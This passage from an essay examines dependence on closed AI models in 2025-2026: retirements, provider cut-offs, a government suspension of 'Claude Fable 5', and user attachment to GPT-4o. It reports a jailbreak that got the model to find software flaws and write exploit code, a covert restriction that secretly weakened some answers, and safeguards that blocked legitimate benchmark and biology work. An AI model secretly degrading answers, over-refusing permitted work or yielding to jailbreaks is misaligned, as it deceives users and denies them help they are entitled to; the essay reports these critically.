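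Dong and colleagues measured whether reruns were still possible but did not attempt any. They cite work by Florian Angermeir and colleagues, who examined 85 software engineering studies that relied on OpenAI models and could not fully reproduce any of them. Retired models and dependence on particular versions were among the causes. But many of the studies lacked usable code or data, and Angermeir's team managed to rerun only a few, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of retiring models. It also doesn't show that the original findings were false.

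An exact version name may not be enough to identify what a researcher ran. The developer's API, a cloud company and a reseller can each offer the same model with different default settings, and some resellers have passed off other models as the one advertised. Dong and colleagues want authors to report the access route and date, any announced retirement date, and a plan for what happens after retirement. The plan could be to publish the model's raw outputs, to name an open-weight substitute and report its results, or to state that nobody will be able to repeat the experiment exactly. None of the four existing checklists they compared covers retirement. Published outputs would let others check the analysis of an old experiment, but not try a different prompt on the old model.

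Researchers can avoid the problem by using open-weight models, which anyone can keep. At the field's three main conferences, the share of papers using one rose from 23% in 2023 to 88% in 2026. Use of closed models also rose, from 33% to 65%, so many papers now include both. However, the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, and a few institutions do much of the work with them. Their use had a Gini index of 0.90 in 2026, compared with about 0.82 for closed models, on a scale from 0 (every institution has an equal share) to 1 (one institution has everything). For a poorly funded laboratory, the only strong model available may be a rented closed one, which the provider can retire.

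### Claude Fable 5's hidden restriction

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it had designed the model to give weaker answers about building frontier language models. A paragraph in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's abilities and risks, disclosed the policy, but users weren't told when it affected an answer. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the original paragraph, which covered requests about topics such as the software used in the first stage of training and the design of specialised chips. Anthropic listed several ways to weaken an answer: changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations as it ran, or applying a small additional set of trained weights. By contrast, Fable 5 openly passed most requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model.

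The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the first safeguards modified the model's capabilities while it ran. It adds that early, unreleased prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. Anthropic said it was concerned that Claude might speed up other AI developers whose systems posed similar risks but lacked comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and Anthropic wanted a technical barrier against those who ignored the terms.

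Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic estimated the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That is about one request in 3,300, so a random sample of 300 requests would have had less than a 9% chance of including an affected one. A customer who received a weakened answer would have struggled to tell it from an ordinary mistake. Outsiders might never have discovered the policy without the paragraph in the system card.

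The estimate counts requests rather than customers, so a company that trains models could have encountered the restriction often. Ready runs a small travel app and had trained a custom model to rank its results. Many ordinary software firms now do similar work, and Ready argued that they couldn't know whether a poor answer came from a model error, an unsolvable problem or the hidden policy. Anthropic says the restriction targets a narrow set of tasks and should not affect the vast majority of AI development. Ready worried that no outsider could check which tasks the restriction covered.

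People criticized the policy within hours, including some who usually support Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

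By 10 June, Anthropic had told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and apologised. The system card's changelog lists the new policy under 11 June. Anthropic's apps now send affected requests to the most recent Opus model and show the user which model answered. The API blocks these requests and returns a reason, unless the developer has chosen to let another model answer. Corrections to the system card on 25 June did not change the policy.

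Anthropic therefore kept the restriction but made it visible. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz defended this outcome. He argued that the company had legitimate reasons for not helping others develop frontier models, even if some of those reasons were competitive, and that its serious mistake had been hiding the restriction. Howard's objection still applies to the visible version, since Anthropic's own staff can use the model for work that customers can't. But customers who see a refusal can take the question to another provider rather than risk acting on a weakened answer without knowing it.

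Visible safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model attempts using a computer's command line. Safeguards interrupted 20.9% of its attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 finished them. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software, the two models' scores differed by only 0.3 points, so the effect depends heavily on the task. Anthropic acknowledged that it had put broad coverage ahead of precision in its safeguards to release Fable 5 sooner.

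Users have suspected other changes that are harder to verify. Goldman reports that developers complained earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, and made it worse. After Fable 5 returned in July from its government-ordered suspension, some users said that it refused basic biology questions and restricted programming more than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests. Anthropic had announced additional safeguards when it restored the model, so a real change is likely, but complaints alone can't show how large it was.

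### Windsurf and Cursor

In two well-known cases, a provider cut off a programming tool, or announced that it would, because of a deal between the tool's maker and a rival. The first tool was Windsurf, which let users choose among several companies' models. In the spring of 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice before withdrawing nearly all the Claude 3 capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf.

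Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners. Windsurf bought some capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, removed Claude from its free plan, and let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts. It also promoted Google's Gemini at a discount.

OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Mohan and some of the staff, and the AI company Cognition bought the rest of the business. Windsurf regained access to Claude. The cut prompted by the planned purchase had lasted only weeks, but Windsurf's customers had fewer models to choose from during that time.

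Cursor, a larger programming tool, received much longer notice. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX had bought the company, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final day. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. SpaceX also owns Twitter, which OpenAI says broke a contract with it after Elon Musk took over, and xAI, which develops the Grok models. OpenAI noted that Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, which gave OpenAI specific grounds for concern about giving SpaceX more access.

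OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the decision, since xAI's models compete with its own and Cursor competes with its programming agent, Codex. The public facts aren't enough to separate these motives. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel only within a limited period after a change of ownership, and OpenAI says it gave the longest notice the contract provided for, which was 76 days. But it refused to supply future models during the notice period, so Cursor stood to miss OpenAI's next model, Astra, even before it was due to lose access to the old ones.

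Whether the cut took effect on 12 November is unconfirmed. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of the platform's user traffic, which many people on social media disbelieved. Truell had an obvious reason to play down the loss, and an average of 5% could include some customers who used only OpenAI's models. But Cursor had alternatives. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division in July. Anthropic said it would increase the computing capacity behind Claude in Cursor.

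Developers can still use OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts. However, several of Cursor's most convenient features work only with models that Cursor itself supplies (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*). Truell said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". OpenAI had never promised that, and its right to cancel after a change of ownership suggests that it wanted to choose whom it supplied.

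### Limits on subscriptions

Providers of closed models seldom change the price per token, but they can in effect charge subscribers more by redefining the allowance that a fixed monthly fee buys. Anthropic, for example, planned to limit Fable 5 to half of each subscriber's allowance. After complaints, the company extended full access until 12 July 2026.

The planned limit would have halved the amount of Fable 5 that the monthly fee bought for a subscriber who used it for everything. This would have effectively doubled its price, apart from any benefit of using the other half of the allowance on weaker models. Someone who used Fable 5 for a third of their work would not have been affected. Anthropic may have lacked the capacity to serve every subscriber without a limit, as Moonshot did later that month after it released Kimi K3.

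A provider or intermediary can also reduce the choice of models within a subscription. On 20 May 2026, GitHub removed all Gemini models and several others from the web version of Copilot Chat. GitHub's *Updates to available models in Copilot on web* (2026) announced the removal as already done, so anyone who had chosen the web version for Gemini had no time to prepare. GitHub said that a shorter list would make answers more reliable. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic remained available at a range of prices.

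### Notice periods and preserved weights

Providers have accepted some limits on how they retire models. Anthropic promises in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before it shuts down a publicly released model. OpenAI promised notice before it removes the former ChatGPT models from its API, but its announcement set no minimum. Sixty days may be plenty for a firm that uses a model to sort mail, but it would be tight for a company like Verint, which has many products to test.

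These promises cover the shutdown of a model version, but much of what providers did in 2025 and 2026 did not involve shutting one down. When Anthropic cut Windsurf's supply of Claude 3 models, it kept selling them to other customers, so the notice it promises before a retirement did not apply. A developer's promise also does not bind an intermediary such as GitHub. Cursor had a separate contract with its own notice period, but smaller customers may lack the bargaining power to get such terms.

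A service can also change while its version name stays the same. Between 9 June and 1 July 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 under three sets of safeguards: the hidden restriction, its visible replacement and the stricter controls that followed the suspension. A researcher who reported only the name would not have told readers which set applied. That is one reason for Dong and colleagues' recommendation that authors also give the date they used a model.

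In November 2025, Anthropic also committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It said it would interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expressed. Anthropic could therefore make an old model available again, for instance to settle a scientific dispute. Storing the weights costs much less than serving the model, because serving requires keeping chips available for requests.

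But Anthropic did not promise to keep every preserved model available to the public. A linguist who used a retired Claude model in an experiment can't repeat it unless Anthropic runs that model again. Even then, the answers might differ if Anthropic had not also kept the old safeguards, hidden instructions and software. The commitment would also lapse if the company closed, unless a successor took it over.

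A provider may also want to give notice but be unable to, as when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the day of the American government's order.

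## When governments decide who may use a model

A closed model runs on machines that its provider controls, so a government with legal authority over the provider can decide who uses the model by ordering the provider to turn some customers away. The American government has this authority over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and began using it in 2026.

### Informal objections

In the spring of 2026, while Anthropic was limiting Claude Mythos Preview to its partners in Project Glasswing, European banks spent weeks asking for access to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Payment Expert (2026) reported that the American government then intervened because it feared that the model's hacking capabilities would spread too widely overseas. Japan's three largest banks raised their request for access with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, when he visited Tokyo in May. According to Jiji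 Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), the Japanese government also lobbied Washington on their behalf.

The newsletter article *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* points out that the White House had issued no order. The White House said it opposed wider access, and Anthropic did not widen it at first. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have waited anyway. In early June, Anthropic expanded the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries and offered Mythos to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

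### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Amazon took its concerns to the government. Officials say Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

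At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The rule covered foreigners working in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

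Lawyers at Spencer Fane put the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes (*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026), but the shutdown took longer. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute, and recorded the first failure at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The API then returned an error recommending Claude Opus 4.8. Software that specified Fable 5 and had no fallback stopped working that night.

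Customers would have faced different problems if Anthropic had been able to apply the order by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that foreign staff can reach a model indirectly, through any internal tool that calls it. If the letting-software firm were American, it might have had to find out the nationalities of its programmers and of the letting agents who use its program.

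Because Anthropic had no nationality check, American customers lost the models too and had the same reason to complain as foreign ones. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. If providers learn to verify nationality, a future order could spare Americans and would probably meet less resistance at home.

### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

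In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. According to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026), he did not explain the basis for this. Anonymous sources have suggested a more specific fear, that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats this as unconfirmed.

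The general worry was reasonable. Someone had just got past the safeguards, which were all that kept the public from using abilities Anthropic itself had judged too dangerous to sell freely. Anthropic also conceded that people would probably one day find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people on such grounds set a standard that would stop all new releases if applied to everyone. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

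The company later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. It also reported that all eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If these results are correct, a Chinese intelligence service could already have got this help from a Chinese model, and the order did nothing to prevent that.

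Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome. The tests also cover only the technique Amazon reported, so they can't show what a better jailbreak would have unlocked. But the government has offered little evidence for its position, and Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

### Whether access is an export

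Export controls normally apply to things that leave the country, such as machine parts or technical drawings. They also cover a *deemed export*, which is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States. A Fable 5 user sends and receives text but never gets the weights.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it. Lutnick had also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries to restrict all foreigners, including Canadians.

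The government could argue that access slowly transfers the technology, because a customer who asks enough questions can distill the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay also considers law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that individual answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. However, Lutnick's letter named the models rather than any particular answers.

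Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later. Even if the order's legal basis was as weak as these lawyers think, that didn't help anyone who needed Fable 5 in the meantime, because Anthropic complied within hours and courts rarely decide such questions in 18 days.

The government may not need an order to restrict who uses a model. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that in late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers after officials asked it to. An executive order of 2 June had described cooperation on new models as voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product may not feel free to refuse.

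### What applied abroad afterwards

Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for organisations on a list attached to his letter and for their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". It covered more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could check a hundred organisations but not the whole public.

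| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Listed American organisations |
| 1 July | The public, with a stricter filter | Listed American organisations |
| September | The public | ENISA as well |

Accounts differ on what the government lifted on 30 June. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says that Mythos 5 returned that day only to approved organisations, but that limited return had begun on 26 June. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (quoted in Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). From then on, the order no longer kept any foreigner from using either model.

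Fable 5 became available again worldwide, on the same terms for foreigners and Americans. Its new filter blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases.

Mythos 5 remained limited to the American organisations even after the licence rule ended. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government on access for its other partners, at home and abroad. Foreign partners were therefore waiting for an informal agreement between the company and the government, with no published rule to consult. tbreak (2026) reported that Anthropic again started with American organisations only when it released Mythos 5.1 in September. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest version is now available to cybersecurity and life-science professionals who pass the company's checks.

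ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos, but did not receive version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The US government caused only part of the delay, because ENISA and Anthropic also spent months negotiating terms. ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

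The order could also return, because Lutnick reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed. The company had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for requiring licences again and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm advises customers to cover government shutdowns in their contracts, including whether and how quickly the provider must move them to another model.

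### When the state is the dependent customer

In an earlier dispute, the American government worried about its own dependence on Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon refused any restrictions. In February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which barred the department and its partners from using the company's products. No American company had received the label before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

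The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. An army that plans around a model needs to know that the model will work during an operation, even if its developer objects. Fable 5's hidden restriction, which Anthropic introduced four months after the designation, somewhat supports this argument. But the argument applies to any provider that can alter a model after the sale, so it does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

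Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views. It had stated its limits openly. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, but the Pentagon also stopped its contractors from using Claude.

Anthropic sued in March and won a preliminary injunction, but an appeals court declined in April to pause the designation. The later rulings also conflict, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Pentagon had made two parallel designations under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear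 the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because an official can act on a real risk out of revenge. The government has also kept using the supplier it calls a risk. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations. It adds that a 5 June directive told agencies to end contracts with any AI company that limits how the government uses its technology.

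A government could instead have a copy of the weights installed on its own machines and approve each update itself. The developer would then be unable to change or withdraw the model, but it could still refuse to supply the next one.

### Exclusions that providers choose

Providers also exclude customers by nationality without a government order. In September 2025, Anthropic, which already refused to sell Claude in China, barred companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another country it doesn't serve. It argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even when they operate abroad. It also said they could use Claude to help rival developers through distillation. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the policy would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds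 of millions of dollars.

This rule depends on who owns the customer, while the June order depended on who the user was. If a Shanghai company bought 60% of the letting-software firm, the firm would lose access to Claude even if its staff, office and tenants were all British. A Chinese citizen employed by a British-owned competitor could keep using Claude. Customers can also easily hide their ownership by going through a reseller, as Anthropic says Chinese developers did in the February 2026 distillation dispute.

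Cutting off a country's users also helps local competitors. OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it would block API traffic from China, and Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu quickly offered OpenAI's Chinese customers free tokens and help switching to their models.

### National models and computing

The events of 2026 gave American allies a similar reason to look for alternatives. The Next Web reported that the French bank BNP Paribas and the Paris developer Mistral had begun work on a European counterpart to Mythos before the June order. In January, the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. The European Commission is building a secure platform for testing advanced models and expects to finish it by the end of the year.

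While its banks waited for Anthropic's Mythos, Japan accepted OpenAI's offer of GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to Cyber Daily. A second provider protects the banks if Anthropic has an outage or changes its terms, but not if the US government limits both companies' models at once, as it was doing with their newest models in the last week of June.

South Korea is paying for domestic models and has tried to define what "domestic" means. It chose five teams in 2025 to compete for state support. In January 2026, it eliminated Naver Cloud, whose entry used weights from Alibaba's Qwen to process images. Yet the country's computing plans rely on more than 260,000 chips from the American company Nvidia. Swiss public institutions also used a supercomputer with Nvidia chips to train Apertus, a fully open model they released in 2025.

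### Foreign chips and foreign clouds

A country that runs its own model on foreign chips is still much harder to cut off than one that rents a closed model. Suppose it has bought 20,000 chips a year for the last five years, and each chip lasts five years. If the supplier's government banned further sales, the country would still have 60,000 of its 100,000 chips after two years, whereas Fable 5's customers had less than five hours before they were cut off. The country would fall behind as other nations bought newer chips, but its hospitals and benefits offices would keep working while it looked for another supplier.

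Such a ban could realistically happen. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that capped chip exports country by country, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. But importers have some bargaining power. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, while a Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

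Renting a foreign company's cloud gives much less protection, even if the data centre is inside the country, because the company must still obey foreign law. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, because the European Union had imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

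A ministry that rents a foreign cloud can reduce this risk cheaply by running an open-weight model there and keeping copies of the weights and its own data elsewhere, so that it can move to another host. Many ministries may need this precaution because, as Chatham House observes, most countries depend on some part of the American technology stack.

A domestic model also has to be good enough for the work. A benefits office that drafts letters could probably manage with a model a year behind the frontier. A bank that wants to find flaws in its software before attackers do needs a model at least as capable as the attackers' models. In the summer of 2026, Japanese and European banks could get one only from the United States.

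## Why the public accepts closed provision

Very large customers can bargain with the developer of a closed model, and governments can give it orders. Everyone else has to accept the service as offered. The ChatGPT app alone reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026). If enough of them refused to rent a model they can't inspect or keep, developers would have to offer different terms. One explanation for developers' control is therefore that the public accepts it.

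People can accept closed provision because they approve of it, are indifferent to it, or are resigned to it. Approving users may prefer to have Google look after the machines, for example. Indifferent users have never wondered who holds the weights. Resigned users object but see no practical way to avoid it. All three count equally as active users, so rising use can't show which attitude is common. If a good, convenient open alternative arrived, resigned users would leave, indifferent users would stay until somebody changed the default, and approving users might not switch at all.

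### Models that come with the product

On 26 August 2026, Salesforce (2026) announced that Claude was the default model in Slack, its workplace messaging service, and in its assistant Agentforce Coworker. Few of the people affected had chosen Claude. An employee uses Slack because the employer bought it, perhaps years ago for its chat channels, and Salesforce picked the model. Salesforce also had a financial interest in the choice, since it owns a stake in Anthropic worth about $5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Salesforce is putting Claude at the centre of its products*.

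The announcement doesn't mention whether customers can select another model. In *The Price of Entry to the Frontier*, the investor Tunguz (2026) argues that business software generally comes with its components already chosen, "take-it-or-leave-it", and that buyers who want a different model have to negotiate for one. Tunguz presents this as opinion, with no data on how often buyers succeed.

Even when people can change a default, many don't. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among similar employees who had to sign up.

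Web search is a closer comparison. Much of the apparent preference for Google was inattention, or a low opinion of a product people hadn't tried lately. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran an experiment with American desktop users. When they required Google users to actively choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. But when they changed users' default from Google to Bing, many never changed it back. Of the Google users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it.

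The evidence for AI models is weaker. Huang credits Android integration and Google's other services for much of Gemini's growth, and TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* puts Gemini's share of the assistant market at 27.7% in May 2026. But Gemini also improved over that period, and nobody has repeated the search experiment with chatbots. ChatGPT fits the theory poorly, because it became the largest assistant even though most of its users had to seek it out.

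Being the default in another company's product also protects the developer less than it seems to. Salesforce expects to spend about $300 million on Anthropic's tokens this year. If it changed Slack's default to another model, most users would probably accept that one just as quietly, and Anthropic would lose them all at once.

### A dollar per agency

Developers have also provided closed models free or almost free to institutions whose members might get used to them. In August 2025, the US General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the price within a week and extended its offer to Congress and the courts. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents.

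These prices are unrelated to cost. At $20 per person per month, an agency with 10,000 staff would pay $2.4 million a year, so $1 is in effect a free trial. This fits the pattern of investing in customers and charging them more later. Unless the agency stays after the price goes up, its sign-up doesn't show that it accepts the product.

The federal offers have produced little evidence on that point. Anthropic's offer was never renewed on ordinary terms, because President Trump told agencies in February 2026 to stop using the company's products. OpenAI's one-year offer ended in August. How many agencies kept ChatGPT at a higher price, and how much they used it afterwards, is unconfirmed.

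Universities have also received discounts. In February 2025, California State University agreed to pay OpenAI $16.9 million for 18 months of ChatGPT for about 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. That is roughly $1.80 per person per month, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus. Students who learn to work with ChatGPT may ask for it in their first job, but they may just as easily use whatever their employer provides.

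Free access alone doesn't seem to keep people using AI apps for long. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) grouped American mobile users by how often they used AI apps, many of which are free. By April 2026, half of the low-frequency users were dropping out each month, and about a quarter of those who had dropped out returned each month. High-frequency users, who made up 8.5% of the whole panel, almost never quit. Apptopia compares them to locked-in subscribers, but the figures cover AI apps in general, so a heavy user who moved from ChatGPT to Gemini would not count as having quit.

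### The protests over GPT-4o

Some users become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many protested on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model as an option for paying subscribers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts by 381 accounts from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

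Few of the posts discussed moving to another company's model. Lai suggests that users saw the companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model, so leaving would not help and they could only protest. In the terms of the earlier examples, this is a switching cost that no rival's discount could cover. The way OpenAI made the change may also have mattered, although the evidence is suggestive at most because only 31 posts used words such as "forced" or "imposed". Of those posts, 52% also appealed to users' rights, compared with 15% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice only indirectly or not at all.

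Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the protest for longer and collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Only 2.3% of the posts with interpretable text were mainly about alternatives. The table shows what users asked for in the 27,560 posts that made an explicit demand. A post could make several demands.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
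|---|---|
| That OpenAI explain itself and answer for its decisions | 46% |
| Access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to changes in the model's behaviour | 21% |
| More control over which model they use | 20% |
| Fair notice and adequate replacements | 12% |
| Long-term preservation, open weights or other independent use | 4% |
| Compensation or other redress | 1% |

Wu used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort the posts. The percentages are rough because Wu has so far checked only the classification of users' reasons, on 200 posts with one human coder. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too wide for coding errors to explain easily. The protesters distrusted OpenAI and wanted it to treat them better. Hardly any asked for their own copy of the model, although that would have been the only lasting protection against another retirement.

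Users won six more months of access to GPT-4o, and OpenAI (2026) says their feedback also shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The restored GPT-4o service wasn't quite the same as before, because by late September 2025 ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through, whichever model the user had picked.

OpenAI announced the final retirement two weeks before it took effect on 13 February 2026. Wu notes that four days after the retirement, OpenAI also withdrew the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT. The newest dated version still on sale was from November 2024, so even users who opened a developer account could no longer reach the exact model they had campaigned for.

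By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates how common the attachment was, because only paying subscribers could choose the model. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. That is still a small minority, and only a minority of those people post under a protest hashtag. The studies are good evidence that attachment can keep a person with a provider, but weak evidence that it is why a billion people stay.

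It is also unclear what the attached users had lost. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that many found the newer model cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, rejects that explanation and suggests that the protest was grief at a broken attachment rather than a judgement about the models' abilities. That may fit the user who lost Rui, but not the people in Lai's sample whose work had depended on GPT-4o.

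### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

Two weeks after GPT-4o's retirement, a different group of users did leave ChatGPT. At the end of February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of Claude, and hours later OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions. By 1 March, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026).

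The QuitGPT campaign claimed more than 2.5 million participants, but Fox 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this total included people who had cancelled, pledged to stop or shared news of the boycott. In June the campaign cited 700,000 pledges to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so it would have lost fewer than one in a thousand even if everyone who pledged had left.

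App data give a better measure, because they don't come from the campaign. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT on Saturday 28 February at about four times the previous day's rate. Yet the number of Americans using it daily was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Uninstalls peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March at three times their average. *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that they were still 132% higher in April than a year before, although an app with many more users will have more uninstalls anyway. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, but ChatGPT led every day after that until at least June.

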